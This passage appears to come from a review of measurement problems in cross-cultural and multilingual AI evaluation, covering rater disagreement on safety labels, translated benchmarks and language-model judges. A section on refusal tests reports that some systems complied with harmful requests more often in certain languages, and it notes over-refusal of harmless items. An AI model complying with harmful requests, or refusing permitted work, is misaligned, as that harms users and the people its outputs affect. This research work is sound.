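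Raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries were alone in considering 289 D3CODE comments unsafe, while raters from secular, self-expression countries were alone in considering 126 unsafe. Both groups rated nearly all the comments, and chance alone would hardly produce such a difference. But the same difference would appear if the first group used the scale more strictly. For most datasets with graded scales, including D3CODE, the researchers counted any rating above 0 as unsafe. Someone who gives a 1 where another person would give a 0 therefore changes the label, even if both consider the comment almost harmless.

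The 10% can also understate what researchers would miss, because it is a share of all items, including those that everyone considers safe. In DICES-990, the Indian raters judged 223 of 990 conversations unsafe, and they were the only group to do so for 107 of them. Without these raters, the dataset would have labeled as safe almost half of the conversations they judged unsafe. Chance affects these numbers too, but averaging over all items clearly hides a lot about one group's judgments.

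Small differences between groups matter most when opinion on an item is evenly divided. In the reanalysis of CREHate, the log odds of a "hate" label were 0.28 higher for raters in the quadrant that contains Singapore than for raters in Australia, Britain and the United States. If half of the raters in those three countries would call a post hateful, about 57% of the Singaporean raters would. A majority vote among five raters would then label the post hateful 63% of the time in Singapore and 50% of the time in the other three countries. For a post that 90% of raters consider hateful, the same shift raises the figure only to about 92%, and the majority in either group would almost always label it hateful.

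The finding that culture explains about 1% of the variation in ratings is therefore consistent with the finding that it changes the label of some posts. Developers learn little about what a typical user finds offensive from that user's country, but a cutoff applied to millions of borderline posts will remove different posts depending on where the raters live. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the strictest group could lead models to refuse too much or to censor.

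### Do scores rise with severity?

The zone model does not show whether groups respond equally strongly to worse material, which is what loadings measure. Two groups could have the same average score even if one group's scores rise steeply from a rude picture to a violent one and the other's barely rise.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared how groups respond to severity. The researchers had no direct measure of severity, so they used an outside judgment of which items are violations. In one version, this judgment came from trained raters following written guidelines, and in another, from all the crowd raters except the group under study.

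The weighted recall area measures how well a group separates violations from harmless items. It is in effect the probability that the group scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Adding one point to every score wouldn't change this probability if the scale had room for it, so the measure doesn't detect the uniform shift that a zone effect detects.

Their monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the scale means something. For each score s, let P(s) be the share of items with that score that are violations. If higher scores indicate worse items, P should rise with s. The researchers compare each P(s) with the highest value reached at or below each lower score i:

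Y(s) = sum over i = 0, …, s − 1 of [P(s) − max(P(0), …, P(i))]

They sum Y over all the scores and divide by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. These invented groups show the effect.

| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Group B | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |

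In group B, a rating of 3 is no more likely than a rating of 1 to indicate a violation, so treating a 3 from this group as worse than a 1 would be a mistake.

The researchers applied both measures to DIVE, whose raters scored about 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 to 4. They divided the raters into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender. With the trained raters' judgments as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas. Among East Asian raters, for example, higher scores between 1 and 3 didn't consistently indicate more violations. These groups still separated violations from harmless images about as well as the others did.

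When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole missed harms that Black raters noticed and that the trained raters' guidelines covered. This reversal limits the comparison with loadings, which assume a shared construct. A low score could mean that a group responds weakly to severity, which would be a failure of metric invariance, or that it responds strongly to a kind of severity the reference leaves out, which would be construct bias.

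The researchers also used 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters who considered religion important and LGBTQ+ raters had lower monotonic precision areas, while raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. An earlier study of the comments suggested that young people may know the slang better, since the comments came from websites where young people are the most active age group. The young raters' higher scores may reflect familiarity with the material more than sensitivity to harm.

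The study shows that an average can hide differences in how strongly groups of raters respond to severity. None of these groups is a country, so it doesn't show whether raters in, say, Egypt and Japan differ in this way. In the toxicity data, the discrimination parameter from item response theory, the usual counterpart of a loading, followed the weighted recall area closely (r above .7) but was almost unrelated to the monotonic precision area (r below .1), so it would not have revealed the plateaus either.

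### Country as a proxy for culture

All the international comparisons use a rater's country to stand for culture, and the result depends on whether that means country of birth, residence or nationality. In DIVE, zones based on country of birth improved the fit (p = .003), but zones based on nationality didn't (p = .34). In PRISM, country of birth worked slightly better than country of residence. Saakyan and colleagues prefer the country of birth or of longest residence, because recent immigrants may not share local values and people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a rating platform. For D3CODE, they had only the country of residence, and they had to leave out all 234 raters in the United Arab Emirates because the zones don't include that country.

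Zones can also combine countries that rate differently. The reanalysis of CREHate put Singapore and South Africa in the same zone, called West and South Asia, although they had the lowest agreement of any pair of countries in that dataset. That grouping probably explains why zones alone didn't improve the fit for CREHate (p = .20), while quadrants, which separate the two countries, did (p = .002).

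A national sample may also be unusual in other ways. Chinese participants in D3CODE gave the lowest average ratings of any country, below 0.6, but two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a higher share than in any other country. All participants had to read English fluently, which makes them less typical in Brazil than in Canada. Davani and colleagues add that calling Australia Western ignores its Aboriginal cultures, and that India has many cultures.

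Even representative national averages can hide gender differences that reverse between regions. In D3CODE, women in English-speaking countries rated comments 0.26 points higher than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points lower. A developer who recruited mostly women would find a larger gap between the two zones than one who recruited mostly men.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking people about their values directly. After rating the comments, D3CODE participants answered 36 questions about moral concerns, such as whether "everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." Their answers gave each person a score from 1 to 5 on six concerns, including Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Davani and colleagues found that Care and Purity scores helped explain the regional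 differences in offensiveness ratings.

A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for Purity was 0.05. A country's average Care score had no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that individual morality matters more. The evidence for that comparison is weak. The estimate for countries was larger, at 0.27 (p = .087), but much less certain because there were only 21 countries. Grouping people by moral profile also didn't reliably produce more agreement than grouping them by region. Agreement ranged from .07 to .18 within the six moral groups and from .09 to .14 within regions.

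Response style could explain part of the link between morality and offensiveness, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. People who tend to choose high numbers will seem both more caring and more easily offended, because they answered both sets of questions on rating scales. But that habit should affect all six moral concerns, and only Care and Purity helped to explain the regional differences.

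## Translated tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal

Translating a test for language models can change what a question means. Faithful translation also poses a problem, because a question about the powers of the US Senate is still about American government when it is in Yoruba.

### What the questions ask

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how common such questions are in MMLU. They had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. By majority vote, 792 (28%) did. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% required Western knowledge, mostly of the United States. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe.

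Of the sampled questions, 68% in the humanities counted as culturally sensitive, but only about 3% in science, technology and mathematics did. In one subject, Moral Scenarios, every sampled question did. Its instructions ask about moral standards in the United States, so a model that applied another country's standards could lose marks.

Singh and colleagues then translated the whole test into 41 languages, with a mix of human and machine translation, and ranked 14 models from 2024. They compared each model's rank on the full sample with its rank on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. The sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 for the other questions.

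Culture is only one possible reason for that difference. The other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the ranking on the whole sample. The sensitive part is smaller, so chance affects its ranking more, and it has a very different mix of subjects. The humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions but 10% of the others, while science and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the others. A model that was good at philosophy and bad at algebra would move up the ranking on the sensitive part even if it was no better than other models on questions about America. Some models also changed rank in English, where translation plays no part.

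The mix of questions affected the averages too. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the others in the full test, but lower in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language.

Better translation didn't always raise scores. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues suspect the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. If so, scores on the machine-translated questions overstate how well the models understand the Yoruba that people write.

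### Questions written locally

Some researchers avoid translation by collecting questions written in each language. For *INCLUDE* (2024), Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from local exams, including university entrance, medical licensing and driving tests. Only about a third of the questions came from subjects where the region makes no difference, such as mathematics.

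These questions are more relevant to local users, but the scores are hard to compare. In Persian, GPT-4o scored 43.2% on professional certification exams and over 66% on geography and sociology. The certification score may be lower because the model has little information about professional practice in Iran, or because the exams are harder.

History allows a better comparison, because many countries examine both their own history and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language with both kinds of exam, except Telugu. This suggests a lack of local knowledge, since the language and the general subject are the same. But national history exams may be more detailed, and therefore harder for anyone. Pupils' marks on the same exams would help distinguish these explanations.

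Local questions don't remove method bias either. When the researchers let GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its score rose by 3.1% on average, but by 17.2% in Uzbek and 13.1% in Armenian. In the languages with the largest gains, the model often explained the background before answering, so the shorter limit had cut off the answer. A developer who set a low limit to save money would have underestimated the model's knowledge when testing it in Uzbek.

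*Global PIQA* (2025) combines both approaches in a test of everyday common sense. More than 350 researchers contributed. For one set of questions, speakers of 136 language varieties wrote 100 questions per variety, with local foods, customs and objects in mind. The other set has 103 questions that two English speakers tried to keep free of cultural references. Native speakers checked the machine translations of these questions into 131 varieties.

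Even some of the neutral questions were dropped. One depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Two questions about compass directions had no equivalent in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language without words for north, south, east and west. If a test kept such questions, they would show differential item functioning (DIF).

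The two sets also have different numbers of options, four in the translated set and two in the local one, so blind guessing scores 25% on the first and 50% on the second. A simple correction puts guessing at zero and a perfect score at 100%:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table applies it to the best model's score on each set in four African languages.

| Language | Translated set | Local set | Translated set, corrected | Local set, corrected |
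|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |

*Global PIQA* attributes the drop in Lingala and Malagasy to weak cultural knowledge, and the correction makes that drop about twice as large. The opposite pattern in Idoma and Ekpeye is harder to explain. The translated questions may still be awkward, since native speakers had to rewrite far more of the machine translation in these two languages than in any other. Alternatively, the local authors may have written easier questions. The two sets have no items in common that could show which explanation is right.

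### Faults in a mathematics test

Mathematics should translate better than common sense, because a sum has the same answer everywhere. The standard test, MGSM, consists of 250 grade-school word problems that professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, although newer models should find the test easy.

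Part of the problem was in marking. The widely used program that extracts a model's final answer is built for English number formats, so it misreads 2.000, which means two thousand in French. Fixing this alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. The translations also had mistakes. In German, a question about how many girls are not in the scouts had become one about how many are, and "5 less" had become "5 times less." The researchers retranslated such questions and reworded 22 English originals that were wrong or ambiguous.

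| Model | English, original test | French, original test | French, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 80.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 82.4% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 98.8% |

Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages mostly disappears, but their method somewhat favors that conclusion. They looked for faults in questions that most of the strong models had failed, and retranslated each one until models could solve it. This procedure would also have removed evidence of any real weakness in French. The problem doesn't apply to the effect of the number format, and smaller models kept a gap even on the corrected test, where Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili.

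MGSM isn't unusual in having such faults. *PluraMath* (2026), which extends the multilingual mathematics test PolyMath to new languages, reports translation errors in PolyMath's existing versions and wrong answers in the English version.

### The order of difficulty

Average scores can't show whether a few bad questions or the whole translation is at fault. To check whether individual questions kept their difficulty and discrimination across languages, Dhar and colleagues fitted item response theory (IRT) models to the answers of about a hundred language models. They used MGSM in eleven languages and 400 Global MMLU questions in seven.

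Their main measure is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well several rankings agree. On MGSM, W was 0.54 for difficulty and about 0.18 for discrimination. The scale is easy to misread because W depends on the number of rankings. If m languages have an average rank correlation of r, then

W = [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

With eleven languages, a W of 0.54 corresponds to an average correlation of .50. Unrelated rankings would give a W of 1/11, or 0.09. The 0.18 for discrimination is close to that and corresponds to an average correlation of only .10. Measurement noise can't explain a figure that low, because when the researchers split the models into halves and estimated discrimination separately in each, the two sets of estimates for the same language correlated at .61.

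Problems that are hard in one language tend to be hard in another, with many exceptions. But how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones in one language barely predicts how sharply it does so in another. This unequal discrimination is a failure of metric invariance.

The formula also shows that the European languages, which agree closely with each other, raised the overall agreement, though much of it remains without them. Dhar and colleagues tested for this by removing the Indo-European languages. They found that W for difficulty on MGSM rose from 0.544 to 0.560 and concluded that there was no inflation. But only five languages remained, and with fewer languages the same average correlation gives a higher W. By the formula, the average correlation fell from .50 to .45. On Global MMLU, where three of seven languages remained, it fell from .52 to .41.

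Models' internal activity provides some support for a shared order of difficulty across languages. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated about 4,000 competition problems into 20 languages and trained simple statistical predictors to estimate each problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. They based the difficulty scores on people's success on the original problems and used the same score in every language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions correlated with these scores at .82 when the predictor was trained and tested in the same language, and at .78 across languages. This shows that the models' internal activity reflects a problem's original difficulty after translation, but it can't show whether translation made the problem harder.

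### How many questions shifted

Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF against English to find the questions that function differently across languages. On MGSM, they used the 63 problems whose ranks were most stable as anchors, then checked whether each of the other 187 had become harder or easier by more than estimation error would explain.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions that shifted, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
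| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of shift, all tested questions | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The highest rates on MGSM were in Swahili and Telugu, at 63% each. On Global MMLU, Swahili had 69% and every other language had less than 27%. Without Swahili, the average would be 24%. The percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers had picked for their stability. If none of the anchors shifted, the 48.3% on MGSM is about 90 of all 250 problems, or 36%.

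The sizes are in log odds, the units of ability and difficulty in IRT. If a problem becomes 1.14 harder in translation, a model with a 50% chance of solving it in English has a 24% chance, and a 90% chance falls to 74%. Pooling both tests, the researchers put the average shift at about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, and at 38 points for the questions that tested positive. A little of this is noise, since a question's difficulty can't be estimated exactly from a hundred models. Two estimates from samples of that size would differ by at least about 0.2 log odds on average even if the difficulty hadn't changed.

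American content doesn't seem to be the main cause. It is most common in humanities questions, yet these shifted least often (23.5%), while science and mathematics questions shifted most often (45.1%). This makes sense for a model. A French pupil may never have studied the US Senate, but a model that learned about it from English text may be able to answer in French as well. The question would then show no DIF, even though it is a poor guide to how well the model serves people in France.

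The subject rates aren't strictly comparable, because the method detects shifts more easily in questions that about half the models get right. Science questions shifted often even though their order of difficulty was more stable than that of the other subjects. This is possible because the gaps in difficulty between questions can change without changing their order.

### What happens to the ranking of models

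A lot of item-level DIF can leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged, but it distorts comparisons between languages far more. If mistranslation makes every model fail the same 20 of 250 problems, each model's score in that language drops by up to 8 percentage points, while the order of the models stays much the same.

Dhar and colleagues used difficulty estimates from one language to pick half of the questions, then checked how well that half reproduced the full test's ranking of models in another language. For models that had played no part in the estimates, the median correlation was .95 for mathematics and .88 for general knowledge. The mathematics figure is less impressive than it looks, because a hundred models of very different ability are easy to put in rough order. Even a random half of the problems reproduces the ranking within a language with a correlation of about .96.

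Leading models' scores are much closer together, so a fault in the test can change their ranking if it affects some models more than others. On the original French test, DeepSeek V3 beat GPT-5 by 11 points. On the corrected test it led by 0.4 points, a difference of one problem. Part of GPT-5's lower score on the original test came from how it wrote numbers, which depends as much on the model as on the question.

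### Choosing anchors when nobody knows which items are sound

All the DIF figures depend on the anchors. In an invented example with six questions in both English and Swahili, the analyst first sets the models' average ability to zero in each language. Three of the questions then look one unit harder in Swahili.

| | First estimate | If A, B and C are the anchors | If D, E and F are the anchors |
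|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of questions A, B and C | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Shift of questions D, E and F | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Models' ability in Swahili compared with English | Set to equal | 1 lower | Equal |

If A, B and C are the anchors, the models are worse in Swahili and translation made D, E and F easier. If D, E and F are the anchors, the models are just as good in Swahili and translation made A, B and C harder. Both accounts predict the same answers. If five questions showed the same gap and one differed, it would be reasonable to conclude that translation had changed the odd one. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) makes the general point that without known anchors, the problem has no unique solution unless the analyst adds an assumption, usually that few items have DIF. That assumption is hard to defend in Swahili, where well over half of the tested questions shifted.

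Analysts who don't know which items are sound usually use the data to choose anchors. According to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of current methods, some start with a provisional set and keep removing suspicious items until the set stops changing, while others rank the items or add them one at a time. A short list of anchors is less likely to include a biased item but fixes the scale less precisely. A biased anchor can shift the whole scale and make sound items look biased. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that after such a search, the usual significance tests may produce false positives at a higher rate than the stated one.

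The study of MGSM and Global MMLU, which chose its anchors from the same answers it then tested, has both problems. An appendix describes a formal DIF test as ill-defined in this setting because language itself affects how well models perform. The significance tests also treat the hundred models as separate respondents. If many of them are versions of the same few base models, as is common on public leaderboards, the study has fewer than a hundred independent respondents.

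The large differences between languages are probably real, since the same method gave 21% in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. The exact rates are less certain, and they may not hold for the strongest models, because every model in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters. All the questions were originally written in English, so the data don't show whether questions written in Swahili would shift as much when translated into English.

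The method also cannot distinguish a mistranslated question from one that is culturally unfamiliar or harder to phrase in Telugu. Repeating the analysis on the corrected version of MGSM would be a simple way to find out how much of the 48.3% comes from faults an editor could fix.

### Refusing harmful requests in ten languages

The same methods apply to a test on which the right answer is to refuse. Developers often report the share of harmful requests that a model complies with in each language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what makes up this percentage. They tested 16 commercial models, most at several randomness settings (61 configurations in total), on a published set of 315 requests in ten languages. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, and a judge model graded the answers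 as safe or unsafe.

They then fitted this IRT model, in which j is the configuration, i the request and L the language:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The table explains the terms and gives invented values for one request, with the discrimination α set to 1.

| Term | Meaning | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The system's general safety | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this system is in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
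| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | 0 | 0 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes all requests | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language in particular | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Chance of a safe answer | 88% | 73% |

A percentage alone would show only the fall from 88% to 73%. In the model, half of that fall, measured in log odds, is due to τ, which is the same as differential item functioning (DIF). A developer could therefore check that request's translation. If δ were the main cause, the system would need more training in that language.

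Separating γ from τ raises the anchor problem again. Zhang and colleagues first tried the standard procedure of removing suspicious items, but it left no anchors because hardly any request behaved the same way in all ten languages. They instead used the 40 requests that varied least and required their gaps to be close to zero. They assumed that most other gaps are small but allowed a few to be large.

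They tested this choice on simulated data where they knew which requests had a gap. When half the requests had a gap, split evenly between easier and harder, 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the affected requests had become harder, 60% were bad, which is worse than picking at random. With a mixture like the one they estimated from the real data, 27% were bad. The method therefore works worst when translation shifts the difficulty of many requests in the same direction, which is also when a developer would most want to detect the gaps.

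The model also gives each request the same discrimination in every language. The study of MGSM and Global MMLU found that discrimination hardly carries over between languages, and a check in the refusal study suggests the same. Even the anchors showed signs of unequal discrimination in three of the nine other languages on average. Part of what the model estimates as a gap may therefore be a difference in discrimination.

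However, the gaps aren't just noise, since estimates from two halves of the data correlated at .90 and including the gaps improved the prediction of held-out answers. It is less certain which requests have the largest gaps. With another language instead of English as the reference, only about 55 of the top 100 requests stayed on the list on average.

A factor analysis found one dominant factor, more than seven times as strong as the next. Systems that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, which supports giving each system a single safety score. On a second dataset, the first factor was only 3.3 times as strong as the next, just above the researchers' cutoff of 3. As with the general factor in intelligence tests, a dominant factor doesn't make average scores comparable across languages.

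### Least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Based on earlier research, Zhang and colleagues had expected the most failures in languages with little training text, and many GPT models showed this pattern.

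Settings of the same model behave almost identically, so the 22 aren't separate findings. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. DeepSeek's gap must also be small, since it gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall. Grok's gap is too large to dismiss this way. The researchers checked whether Grok had merely failed to understand the requests in other languages, and found signs of this in only 2.2% of its answers.

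Translation may also have weakened the requests, which were all written in English. The pattern appeared again in a second dataset, but that doesn't rule out this explanation because the second dataset was also translated. The differences between companies are better evidence against it. Every system received the same translations, so weaker wording should have made them all look safer outside English, but many GPT models looked less safe. The companies' training probably differs in ways that affect these results, though the study doesn't identify them.

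### Translation quality and cultural gaps

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but a rare fault can have a large effect where it occurs and still explain little variation overall. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. The average gap was 0.58 for these and 0.13 for the good translations. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Developers can reasonably trust the average translation in this dataset but should still check the outliers.

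The native speakers also looked at 30 requests that had a perfect translation and an extreme gap, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some requests referred to American institutions or other things foreign to the target culture. In five of the 12, the translation kept the meaning but changed the tone, so the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal than in English.

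These explanations are plausible, but the speakers examined only requests with extreme gaps. If mismatches are just as common among requests with no gap, they don't explain the gaps. The other 18 requests are still unexplained.

Some items are also doubtful in every language. Another model rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about protecting oneself from credit card fraud. Refusing that request earns the same credit as refusing a dangerous one, so part of the score measures caution rather than safety.

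## Language models as judges in many languages

The refusal study in ten languages produced about 1.9 million answers, far too many for people to read, so it used a judge model. Using a judge is now standard practice, but it adds another possible source of error to comparisons between languages. If the judge is more lenient in Bengali than in English, systems will look safer in Bengali even if they behave identically in both.

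Judge models are easier to test for measurement invariance than people are. Nobody can rate an answer equally well in 23 languages, but a researcher can show one model the same answer in all of them. If the translations are faithful, every version should get the same score. Each translated answer then serves as an anchor item, so the analyst doesn't have to find anchors in the data. Translation is the weak point, because a clumsy version is a worse answer and deserves a lower score.

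### The same answers in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four judge models and four reward models. They used a set of English requests, each with a better and a worse answer, that professionals had translated into 22 other languages. The judge models scored answers from 1 to 5, following instructions in the same language as the answer. The reward models received only the request and the answer.

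The judge models' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English near the bottom at 3.25. The reward models gave their highest scores in Greek and Hebrew and their lowest in English. They tended to give higher scores in languages that make up a smaller share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages (a rank correlation of −.81). One might expect the opposite, because models usually perform worse in these languages and clumsy translation should lower scores.

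Two newer judges showed the same pattern. On safety questions, the gap between the most leniently and most strictly scored languages was 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. Neither was among the strongest models of 2026, so the pattern may not hold for those.

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it rates the better of two answers higher. That check can't detect a shift in all of a language's scores, because the shift, like an intercept, cancels out when two answers are compared. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B rated the better answer higher in 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one cutoff to all languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one pair, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepts that premise.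 The model scored this answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

Zhou and colleagues measured the shift only on the worse answer of each pair, so it has two possible explanations. The judges may add something to every score in Hindi (a difference in intercepts), or they may detect fewer faults in Hindi (a difference in loadings). In the second case, a judge that gives a good and a bad answer 4.5 and 2.5 in English might give them 4.2 and 3.0 in Hindi. It would still score the good answer higher, and the bad answer's score would rise by half a point, but the judge wouldn't be raising every score.

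Some of the results point to the second explanation. Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored the better answer higher in 99% of the English chat pairs, but in only 83% of the Hindi pairs and 74% of the Hebrew ones. The reward models' scores also varied less from answer to answer in Hindi, Persian and Turkish than in English, as they would if the models were less sensitive to quality. Scoring the better answers too would show how much of the shift comes from lenient scoring.

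Subtracting each language's average score reduced the gap in pass rates between the most and least favored languages from 33 percentage points to 12, averaged over the reward models. But this correction can't help a judge tell good Hebrew answers from bad ones.

### Does uncertainty raise the score?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model has a less definite idea of good writing in an unfamiliar language and therefore marks more generously. They measured uncertainty as the model's total surprise at an answer:

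surprise = −Σ log P(token | request and preceding tokens)

An answer has low total surprisal when the model assigns high probability to its words. For one model, the average total was 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew for the same content. Languages with higher totals also tended to get higher scores, with correlations of .35 to .67 for individual reward models.

Language still predicted the scores after the researchers controlled for surprise, so uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. The relationship between surprise and scores within languages is also inconsistent. In all 23 languages, one reward model gave higher scores to more surprising answers on difficult chat questions, while another gave them lower scores. Total surprise grows with the length of an answer, so these opposite results may just mean that one model scores longer answers higher and the other doesn't.

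### Switching between English and Chinese

Even when a judge only has to choose between two answers, its choice can depend on the language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) took 419 pairs of answers with a known winner and used GPT-4.1 mini to produce a Chinese version and a mixed Chinese-English version of each. Four judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek then compared each pair in both orders.

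Compared with English, the Chinese and mixed versions changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the judges' decisions. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 12.1% of the English comparisons on average. The judges were therefore already unstable in English, and rewording the English might have changed about as many decisions.

The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a language effect because all four judges were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. But no bilingual reader checked the translations. If the translating model corrected some of the faults in the worse answers, the known winners were no longer clearly better, and even a perfect judge would have lost accuracy.

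The judges were less accurate in Chinese, but they showed no preference for English when they compared an English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie 82% to 98% of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English version 2.6% of the time.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

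Part of the problem could lie in the instructions rather than the judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine ways of instructing a judge, such as asking it to reason first, giving it a role, showing it sample scores or translating the instructions. Four openly available models produced more than a million scores across 27 languages, mostly for answers and translations that people had written as correct references.

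The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy explained 1.2%. The combination of judge and strategy explained another 5.6%, so a strategy that raises one judge's scores may lower another's. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's scores by 0.83 points on average and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores in Yoruba fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale.

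Gemma's increase is weaker evidence than it seems because its scores were oddly low with the baseline of plain English instructions, averaging 2.29 for correct answers to questions. Its scores were normal with every other strategy, so almost any change to the instructions would have raised them. Aya's fall has no such explanation, though native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages.

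Mehrabi and colleagues also found that the strategy determined which languages scored higher. Low-resource languages scored 0.13 points higher than English when the instructions were in English throughout, but English scored 0.21 points higher when judges reasoned first. Both figures depend heavily on mathematics, where each language had only eight problems. Without mathematics, English would score higher in both cases, by less than 0.1 points.

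Having the judge reason before scoring gave the most even scores across languages, but giving it a role produced the best agreement with human ratings. Evenness alone is a poor reason to choose a strategy, because a judge that gives everything a 4 would have perfectly even scores.

### How a judge's habits can change the winner

Judge models' scores shift differently from one language to another, so even a comparison within one language can depend on which judge made it. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judge models score the same software, written by AI agents for 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points out of 100 higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. In total, seven of the 15 pairs of judges switched order between languages. The study ranks judges by the scores they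 give, so the top judge is the most generous one and not necessarily the best.

Statisticians call this an interaction between judge and language. It adds the same amount to every score that one judge gives in one language, so systems that share a judge and a language keep their order, but the order can change when two developers use different judges. In this invented example, two judges score the same answers in both languages.

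| Average score | English | Swahili | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Judge 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both judges | 75 | 65 | 70 |

One developer uses Judge 1 to score system P, which gets 78 in English and 58 in Swahili. Another uses Judge 2 to score system Q, which gets 74 in both languages. P's score is 4 points higher than Q's in English and 16 points lower in Swahili. But in both languages, P is 2 points below Judge 1's average for that language, and Q is 4 points above Judge 2's.

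Mahmood and colleagues estimate the interaction by double-centering, which removes both the judge's average and the language's average:

interaction = judge's average in the language − judge's average overall − all judges' average in the language + overall average

For Judge 1 in English, the interaction is 80 − 70 − 75 + 70 = 5. It is −5 for Judge 1 in Swahili and Judge 2 in English, and 5 for Judge 2 in Swahili. Subtracting the interaction from the systems' scores gives P 73 and Q 79 in English, and P 63 and Q 69 in Swahili. Q now leads by 6 points in both languages, and the correction requires no human ratings.

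### What double-centering assumes

The method works here because the two judges are equally generous overall. If Judge 2 gave 10 points less in both languages, double-centering would not remove that difference, and P would win by 4 points in both. The correction also leaves the Swahili scores 10 points below the English ones. The answers may be worse in Swahili, or both judges may be too harsh on them, and the table can't show which. Double-centering would also miss any generosity toward Hindi and Hebrew that the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study share.

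Every judge must also score every item in every language. The calculation assumes that a judge is equally harsh or lenient on all tasks in a given language. If a judge is harsh on Swahili poetry but not on Swahili arithmetic, subtracting a single number for Swahili will not correct either score properly.

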